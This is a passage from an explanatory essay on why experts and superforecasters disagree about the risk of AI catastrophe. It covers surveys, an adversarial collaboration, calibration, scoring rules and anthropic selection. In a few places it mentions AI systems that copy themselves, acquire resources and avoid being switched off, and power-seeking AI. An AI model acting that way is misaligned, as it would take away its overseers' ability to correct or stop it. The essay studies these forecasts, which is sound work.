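The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Suppose one person puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The first moves to about 1% and the second to about 77%, so the gap in percentage points triples even though they agree about what the evidence means. The second person's odds are 333 times the first's both before and after the evidence. This ratio of odds is a steadier measure of disagreement than the difference in percentage points. It was about 8 for the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters.

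The failure to converge therefore does not prove that anybody reasoned badly. Karger and colleagues nevertheless suspect that some participants did. They argue that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when no result is likely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, where the organisers would soon check them. This is consistent with biased reasoning, but equally consistent with a sincere belief that the danger will come from later, more capable systems. The same people also overestimated other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk, perhaps because they had mostly talked to people who shared their fears.

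### Different knowledge

The estimates may differ because one side hasn't heard the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, and analysed 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

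Respondents in the "tool" cluster knew less of the safety literature. Field's main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little.

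The link between knowledge and worry is weak. The correlation between knowing this idea and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). The correlation also doesn't show who is right. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, but worried people may also be more likely to read about it. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary because they work with it, and knowing a field's vocabulary is not evidence that its claims are true. A sceptic could even make the reverse of Field's argument, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself.

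Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. Three passages were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the four passages had similar effects. The reading took only a few minutes, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, but the result agrees with the large survey of AI researchers, where people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

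### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a much more intensive exchange, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's case fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers chose 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had written good explanations. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the chance above 10%. Most of the concerned group came on the recommendation of people in the effective altruism movement, including staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded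 the project.

The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group. They read a long series of essays on why AI might be dangerous and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants also had regular video calls with someone from the other group. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

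The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, with "existential" defined more narrowly than usual. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people or a trillion dollars of yearly output for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count.

| | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio of odds |
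|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 25% | 333 |
| End | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |

The gap narrowed by a fifth when measured in percentage points, but by about 8% on a logarithmic scale of odds, where each doubling of the odds counts the same.

Much of even this small change was a response to the news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had become more attentive to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Their estimates of catastrophe depended partly on how they expected governments to act, and they revised them before any disaster had occurred.

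This kind of stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and 41% found the question too complicated for a simple answer.

### Different starting points

If the two groups understood each other, different priors may explain why they disagreed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They thought many separate things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100, and that killing every last human would be hard even for a capable AI. The concerned group started from the history of species. The arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The group therefore thought humanity's prospects would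 be poor once AI was far more capable than we are, and that many things would have to go right for us to survive.

Each group thus placed the burden of proof on the other. History includes both long periods of continuity and the extinction of many species, but forecasters cannot determine from history which is the right comparison for advanced AI. They have to choose one before they can interpret the evidence about AI.

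The groups also disagreed about what should change a person's mind. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics distrusted them and wanted real demonstrations. On one of the project's questions, both groups saw a 5% chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought about it carefully would accept. Such a solution would cut the median concerned estimate to 2% but leave the median sceptic's estimate unchanged.

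*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, also concludes that the two sides differ less over morals than over causal models, forecasts, and ideas of what intelligence and control are. Several of the sceptics in the collaboration said that even a 1% risk would be alarmingly high, so they did not care less about extinction than the other side did.

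### Events that would narrow the gap by 2030

People with different priors may still disagree about something that events will soon settle. The organisers and participants collected about 250 candidate questions and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

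The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answer for a typical pair, a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. Their gap is 22.7 points. If METR reports these abilities, Blake would barely move and Yael would rise to 30.5%, a gap of 30.3 points. If it does not, Yael would fall to 19.4%, a gap of 19.2 points. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which pool to about 22%. The expected gap is then

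0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The organisers, who use a logarithmic measure, report a remaining gap of 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5%. On either calculation, answering the best question they found would narrow the 23-point disagreement by roughly one point. All of the narrowing comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

Blake is unusually unresponsive here. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave the finding only a 1% chance, while the median concerned participant gave it 25%. These forecasts were made a few weeks after GPT-4 appeared, so we can't tell from them what either group would say about the AI systems of 2026.

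For both groups, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median superforecaster in the tournament reached 5%. This may be loyalty, but it is also reasonable to think that when people whose judgement you trust change their minds, they have probably seen something new.

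The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the United States would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10%. Yet such a law would not change either group's median estimate of catastrophe. The participants also considered two AI-caused disasters by 2030, the later one deadlier. In a forecast that took about ten minutes, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if such disasters occurred was 37%. In a version that took about an hour, it was 17%, lower than if no such disasters occurred. The difference could be noise in a group of 11, or people who think for longer about a deadly accident may begin to consider what governments would do afterwards.

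### Expectations beyond 2100

Despite their different headline estimates, both groups were about 90% confident that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptical group's was 2450.

The concerned participants' and sceptics' estimates were closest for the next 1,000 years. The organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance of at least one of them and the median sceptic gave 30%, an odds ratio of only 1.6.

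The sceptics' 30% over 1,000 years is more consistent with their tiny figure for 2100 than it looks. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance of such an outcome before 2100 would be about 2.7%, and that figure includes outcomes much milder than extinction. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1%.

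That last question helps to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the harm. The median concerned participant answered 32%, so the ratio of odds was 47. Replacing existential catastrophe with mass death, while keeping the deadline, reduces the ratio from 208 to 47. Then extending the deadline to 1,000 years and including a wider range of harms reduces it to 1.6. On the logarithmic scale, the first change removes about 28% of the disagreement and the second about 64%.

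These shares are rough, since they rest on the medians of two groups of 11. The near-agreement over 1,000 years may also mean less than it seems to, because nobody has practice with such forecasts, and people who don't know the answer may settle on similar middling numbers without sharing any reasoning. Even if the agreement is real, a risk in 2045 calls for very different policies today than a risk in 2450.

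Besides timing, Rosenberg and colleagues name three long-run expectations that divide the groups: how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to the danger. The third is a disagreement about politics, and one sceptic complained that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails".

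### Who becomes an expert

The collaboration's 333-fold gap arose partly because the organisers chose people from opposite ends of the range of views. In the tournament, the ratio of odds for extinction from AI was about 8, and selecting people for their views multiplied it roughly fortyfold.

Career choices can create the same selection effect without an organiser. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) had to decide whose forecasts of engineered pandemics to believe, because the tournament's experts and superforecasters also disagreed about those. He argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are unusually likely to study them and so become experts. He sees no comparable reason for people who are too optimistic about them to enter forecasting contests and do well. Superforecasters also get feedback from events when their general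 optimism leads to bad forecasts, while experts on extinction may never get such feedback.

The argument about experts is plausible, but Clancy judges the forecasters too quickly. Forecasting contests that cover a year or two often reward people for expecting little change, because little usually changes in that time. They may select for a habit that produces bad forecasts when something unprecedented happens. People may also enter a field because the danger is real, so even if selection explains why a group's median estimate is high, it doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

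People who don't fear AI may also decline to answer surveys about it. Field lists this among the weaknesses of his study, and with a response rate of about 10% he can't rule it out.

Selection explains only part of the gap in the tournament, though. In the much larger 2023 survey, where safety specialists were a small minority, the median AI researcher gave 5%, higher than the 3% from the tournament's self-selected AI experts. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and had no deadline, so its answers should be somewhat higher. But if high estimates came only from people who had joined the field out of fear, the survey's median should have been much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

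### General pessimism

The experts also gave higher estimates for risks outside their own subjects. Clancy points to a tournament question about the chance that, by 2100, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact or supervolcano eruption will kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. AI has nothing to do with that chance, yet the third of participants most worried about AI put it at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%.

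This fourteenfold difference is larger than the eightfold difference between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI. A general tendency to give high or low numbers could therefore explain the whole tournament gap. That is an upper limit, because the fourteenfold difference is between the most worried third and the least worried third, and the experts and superforecasters as groups were closer together than that.

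Clancy concludes that the experts are probably too pessimistic, and puts the chance that the superforecasters are right at about three in four. The correlation alone doesn't support that much confidence, because it could reflect a consistent view of the world rather than a bias. Somebody who believes modern civilisation is fragile, and that a large shock would set off famine and war, has good reason to give a higher number for both asteroids and AI.

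The estimates may also differ because some people never give very small probabilities. A forecaster who never goes below 0.1% will appear alarmed about every risk, including asteroids and AI.

### Percentages or odds

An experiment by the tournament organisers suggests that the way a question is asked may explain some of the difference. When members of the public were given examples and asked to answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates were lower for extinction from any cause by 2100 as well as for extinction from AI. For extinction from any cause, the median was about 1 in 30 million, 1.5 million times lower than the median of 5%, or 1 in 20, among people who answered in percentages.

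Most of these people probably had no number in mind and put one together from what was in the question. Someone with a settled belief would not change it by a factor of a million because of the answer box.

The response format alone cannot explain why the tournament's experts and superforecasters disagreed, because both groups answered the same questions in percentages. It could contribute if it affected the experts more, which is plausible because superforecasters have more practice with small probabilities. A relatively small effect would be enough. If percentages inflated the experts' odds eightfold and did not change the superforecasters', the format would explain the whole difference. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment involved only the public.

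But even experienced forecasters can disagree widely about very small probabilities. At the end of the collaboration, after a median of 80 hours of work, the sceptics' estimates still ranged from 0.0001% to 2%. The highest was 20,000 times the lowest, a far larger ratio than that between the two groups' medians.

### How much each explanation could account for

The explanations overlap, so adding up the share of the disagreement each one explains would count some of it twice. A pessimist, for example, is more likely to enter the field, to find the history of extinct mammals persuasive, and to expect governments to fail.

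Lack of knowledge explains the smallest share of the difference, at least among people willing to study the subject. In Field's sample, it explains about 5% of the variation in one opinion. In the collaboration, the gap narrowed by about 8% over eight weeks of instruction and debate, partly because of the news. Disagreement about the next few years also explains little. Answering the best single question was expected to narrow the gap by about 5%. Several surprises together might narrow it more, but the participants did not forecast the effect of combinations.

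Different expectations about the long run explain most of the gap between the collaboration's two groups, perhaps nine-tenths on the logarithmic scale if their agreement over 1,000 years is genuine. But this mainly raises the question of why one group expects AI to dominate by 2045 and the other expects it four centuries later. Different priors are the best-supported answer, although no experiment has separately measured how much of the gap they explain.

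General pessimism could explain any share of the eightfold gap in the tournament, up to all of it, and selection would help explain why the pessimists ended up among the experts. Both are possible causes, but the size of their effects is unknown. The answer format matters most when someone compares numbers from different studies, or compares experts with the public, because it can then outweigh all the other causes.

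## What calibration means for an event that happens at most once

If months of argument leave forecasters as far apart as before, waiting to see who was right is unlikely to settle their disagreement about AI catastrophe. Meteorologists can check their forecasts against results because they forecast rain every day and learn the outcome the next. Forecasters estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 will see only one outcome, and they would learn very little from the most likely one, which is that no catastrophe happens.

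### Calibration, resolution and accuracy

*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) describes the usual check for calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they put the chance of rain at 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. The days need not resemble one another, and nobody has to know the "true" chance of rain on any of them.

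Calibration is a property of a long list of forecasts. For a single forecast, the share of forecast events that happen can only be 0 or 100%, so every probability in between would count as miscalibrated. Adding the AI forecast to a longer list hardly helps. If someone gives 100 events a 10% chance each, and an AI catastrophe is one of them, its outcome can change the overall share by only one percentage point.

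A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be nearly useless. Suppose it rains on 30 of every 100 days in some city. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, as Dawid points out, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Accuracy, or how close the forecasts come to what happens, depends on both calibration and resolution.

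### Two scoring rules

The Brier score measures accuracy by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes this as the simplest benchmark. In the rainy city, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The table compares three forecasters there over the same 100 days.

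| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 60% on 40 days (24 of them wet), 10% on 60 days (6 wet) | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 |
| 80% on the same 40 days, 10% on the same 60 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.166 |

The overconfident forecaster in the last row is badly calibrated on 40 days out of 100, but still beats the one who always states the base rate.

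The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 for a forecaster who gave the outcome 100% and about 2.3 for one who gave it 10%.

Under both rules, a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she reports the probability she actually believes. The next table shows the expected penalties for three possible answers from a forecaster who believes that an event has a 10% chance. It also includes a naive rule, under which the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome.

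| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.470 | 0.108 |
| 10% (her belief) | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.180 |
| 30% | 0.130 | 0.441 | 0.340 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules she does best by stating her belief. Under the naive rule she does better by saying 1%, and best by saying 0%. A rule is called proper if no answer has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse one. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) showed that, for a finite number of possible outcomes, all strictly proper scores split into parts as the Brier score does.

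The Brier and logarithmic rules treat very small probabilities differently. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.98, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets almost exactly 1. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8, and the penalty for a forecast of 0% would be infinite. The choice of rule could therefore change how forecasters rank in a contest about rare disasters.

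### How little a quiet period reveals

Suppose one person gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' figure for extinction in the 2022 tournament. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the pessimist had given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the optimist 0.996. The likelihood ratio between them is

0.90 ÷ 0.996 ≈ 0.904

Someone who started with even odds on whether the pessimist or the optimist was right would, after more than 70 years without a catastrophe, favour the optimist by 52.5% to 47.5%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring the pessimist by 25 to 1, because the pessimist gave it a 10% chance and the optimist gave it 0.4%.

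Surviving the forecast period would not settle even very large disagreements. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The highest answer is ten billion times the lowest, but the chance of surviving those five years is 90% under the highest and almost 100% under the lowest, so survival would give a likelihood ratio of only 0.90 between them.

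Yearly forecasts add data, but slowly. If one person puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, the ratio after *n* quiet years is

(0.99 ÷ 0.999)<sup>*n*</sup>

After ten years this is about 0.91. It takes about 330 years to reach 1 to 20, a common threshold for strong evidence.

Testing a single estimate raises the same problem. If the true risk is 1% per trial, the chance of no event in *n* independent trials is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which drops below 5% only at about 300 trials. Testing an estimate of 10% risk by 2100 takes fewer trials, but each trial is a separate Earth going through the century. If 29 Earths all came out unharmed, the 10% estimate would begin to look implausible.

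These sums are correct only if the risk stays constant, which few people worried about AI believe. They expect the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet, so a quiet 2026 is about as likely on their view as on a sceptic's. The likelihood ratio for ten quiet years could therefore be even closer to 1 than 0.91.

Long records make the method powerful. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied it to natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the extinction rate is *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, and with a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, it would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. They could therefore rule out higher natural rates with great confidence, but they add that no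 such guarantee exists for dangers our ancestors did not face.

One way to get more data is to count smaller disasters and extrapolate, but titotal uses terrorism to show how unreliable this can be. Researchers recorded more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives about a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction within 50 years. However, the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer a thousand times smaller, and its slope had already changed a lot during the 50 years. The record of deaths from AI is much thinner and comes from today's systems.

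### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scoring rules break down for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to score a forecast that came true. If a forecaster believes that extinction has a 10% chance and says so, her expected Brier penalty is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.009, since she receives a score only in the 90% of cases where extinction doesn't happen. If she says 0%, her expected penalty is zero. The Brier and logarithmic rules are no longer proper here, because both give her a better expected score for denying the risk than for reporting what she believes.

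An audience that ranks forecasters by reputation creates the same incentive. As long as people are alive to compare records, extinction has not happened, so the forecaster with the lowest estimate of it is ahead. Because the likelihood ratio is 0.90, this lead means little, but a ranking would not show that. Forecasts of a global catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity avoid this problem because the survivors could score them, but there would still be only one outcome to score.

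### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that we can't infer from the Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare. However common these events are, anyone who looks back at history belongs to a species that has survived so far and lives in a place that escaped destruction.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how much survivors underestimate the risk of a catastrophe when they rely on their own history. In its example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, in 45 an eruption kills everyone, and in five humanity survives one. Only five of the 55 surviving worlds, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimate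 the risk from that record will put it at one in 11 instead of one in two, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the count of worlds but rejects the conclusion, because it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Suppose a geologist finds one eruption in the last 11 periods and wants to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 11 or 1 in 2. Among worlds that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect that worries Ćirković and colleagues. But a world would survive all 11 periods only 0.14% of the time at the higher chance, against 39% at the lower, so survival favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower chance by about 72 to 1, exactly the ratio the geologist would get by treating eruptions like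 coin flips and ignoring survival.

The effects cancel because, once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that humanity survived them doesn't depend on how likely each eruption was. Thomas applies the same reasoning to events nobody could survive. Their absence from our past is still evidence that they are rare, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

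Choosing cases because they survived biases an estimate. In one of Thomas's examples, a man seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet, because he could have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have strong evidence in its favour. An estimate also goes wrong if it uses the frequency of disasters among survivors as evidence but leaves out the fact that they survived, a mistake Thomas finds in the earlier papers.

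Thomas's argument is convincing for the volcano, but it relies on the contested principle that people should match their beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, without worrying about what they would believe if they had no idea which observer they were. Philosophers who start from the case where people don't know which observer they are can reach other answers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could matter for natural extinction. In their simplest model, where the ability to study the past arises by chance at a constant rate, it changed their upper bounds by less than a factor of two. The effect became severe only when they assumed that a species needs a long and nearly fixed time, such as 195,000 years, before it can study its own past, which they consider implausible.

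The dispute makes little difference to estimates of AI risk. Ćirković and colleagues say that the bias they describe affects hazards whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own record, and that deep history generally holds little information about human-made dangers. A quiet century has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the pessimist and the optimist if survivors can learn nothing from their survival, and 0.90 if Thomas is right. Even on the older view, the bias nearly disappears for a global catastrophe that humanity would almost certainly survive. With a 99% chance of survival, the formula in *Anthropic Shadow* gives an underestimate of at most about 1%.

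### Whether an untestable probability means anything

A 10% estimate can have meaning even if no likely observation counts for or against it, because it has to fit with the same person's other estimates. Suppose someone gives a 12% chance to a global catastrophe caused by AI and an 8% chance to a global catastrophe from any cause. By her own numbers, $12 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if AI causes a catastrophe, and $8 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens from any cause. A trader could sell her the first ticket and buy the second from her, which would leave her $4 down. If AI then causes a catastrophe, the two payments cancel, and if something else does, she owes another $100. She loses money whatever happens, and Dawid and other statisticians call a set of probabilities incoherent when it allows such a guaranteed loss.

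But the person at 10% and the person at 0.4% can both be coherent, so we can't use coherence to decide which of them to believe. Dawid also proved that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose such a forecaster names a temperature each day that he considers equally likely to be too high or too low, and 80% of the actual temperatures are higher. He would have to attribute this to bad luck. A forecaster can therefore be coherent and badly wrong, with no way to discover the error from within his own beliefs.

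An untestable estimate can also guide bets on events that people will live to see. Carlsmith's six-step argument implies a chance of about 13.5% that power-seeking AI systems cause more than a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65). Anyone who disagrees with that figure can bet against it, and the winner can expect to be paid in most cases where the damage occurs. But the bet tests only the first four steps, not whether such damage would lead to a permanent loss of power.

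The remaining defence is that the same person makes other forecasts, which others can check. *The calibration question* (1984) partly supports this defence. It dismisses long-run frequency as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion. On that view, a good record on other questions can make a forecast about 2100 somewhat more credible. Readers have to decide how much more by judging whether an AI catastrophe resembles those questions. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* considers a person seeking an expert's advice about a single event, and suggests that calibration can't usefully be defined without reference to the person who receives the advice.

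A forecaster who was perfectly calibrated on 1,000 resolved questions could still be wrong about the risk of an AI catastrophe by a factor of 100, because those questions may not have tested the beliefs behind that estimate. The available evidence on whether forecasting skill carries over comes from forecasters' records on resolved questions and from past risk estimates for reactors and spacecraft.

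## Indirect tests of the forecasters

Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, but the people who make them also answer questions that resolve sooner. Researchers have checked those answers and tried two ways of learning from the long-run forecasts themselves. There is also an older record from engineering, where analysts estimated the chance of rare disasters and operators then ran the machines for decades.

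### Accuracy on short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers. They concerned AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI improved faster than either the superforecasters or the experts had expected, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual result on four tests of AI.

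| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each test, the experts assigned the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the tests were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflected the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four, and one piece would favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1.

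On climate technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. We can't tell from this whether the AI experts had special insight or whether specialists tend to expect fast change in their own field.

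Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

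Earlier research on political and economic forecasts had a similar result. Experts struggled to outperform specialists from other fields or extrapolation from past rates, according to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Such rules are a poor standard for forecasts of catastrophe, though, because a rule that predicts no change gives an unprecedented disaster no chance and appears correct until the disaster happens.

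The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held particular views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good short-run record gives no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates for 2100. This is the most direct evidence available on whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophic risk, but the test of skill had only 38 questions, and several of them depended on the same few technologies. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project that identified the first superforecasters, estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. When luck makes up much of each person's score, even a real link between skill and beliefs will look weak.

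In a 2026 report on what experts and superforecasters think about the future of AI research, the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

People who underestimated AI's progress can be presumed to have underestimated its danger only if they thought the danger was low because they expected little of the technology. Most of the risk by 2100 is the chance that very capable AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it would cause a catastrophe. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics were already about 90% confident that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. If the tournament's superforecasters thought the same, raising that 90% to 100% would increase their 0.38% estimate of extinction only to about 0.42%.

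The speed of progress could matter more than whether capable AI arrives. The experts on the institute's standing panel put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 about five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Anyone who shares that view and has been surprised by AI's pace should raise their estimate. But by the panel's figures, someone who raised their probability of rapid progress from 10% to 40% would raise their estimate of the risk from 2.8% to 5.2%, which is less than double. Superforecasters therefore have a reason to raise their estimates, but probably not by enough to close an eightfold gap with the AI experts.

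More tournament questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The answer will again test expectations about capability. Both groups gave most existential risks by 2030 very low probabilities, so the absence of a catastrophe by then will hardly show which group was more accurate.

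### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In reciprocal scoring, organisers ask forecasters the long-run question itself and score their answers against other people's forecasts, because the true answer is not yet known. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two teams, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. The tournament used a similar bonus.

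Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give an example of why this might produce honest forecasts. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would say 0 if they made no effort, 100 million after a quick internet search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these numbers would win if everyone chose it. Suppose Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does. They can match her only by doing the modelling themselves, so 500 million becomes the only stable outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an option people settle on when they want to coordinate but can't communicate.

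The argument assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. This is false for AI catastrophe, since the two groups in the adversarial collaboration gave estimates of 0.12% and 20% after eight weeks of work. If Bob knows that Anna has studied the subject but not which group she resembles, he doesn't know which number to match.

Karger and colleagues give several reasons forecasters might not report what they believe. Someone who thinks the other team is too optimistic may copy its optimism. Someone who has found an obscure article may ignore it, expecting that the other team has not seen it. Large teams reduce this second problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. Forecasters might also be lazy or collude with a friend on the other team. Organisers can discourage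 laziness by requiring forecasters to explain their reasoning, and collusion by keeping team membership anonymous.

The remedy for expected bias is to recruit forecasters whose track records are so good that nobody expects them to be biased. This is hard to do for extinction, because nobody has a track record of forecasting it.

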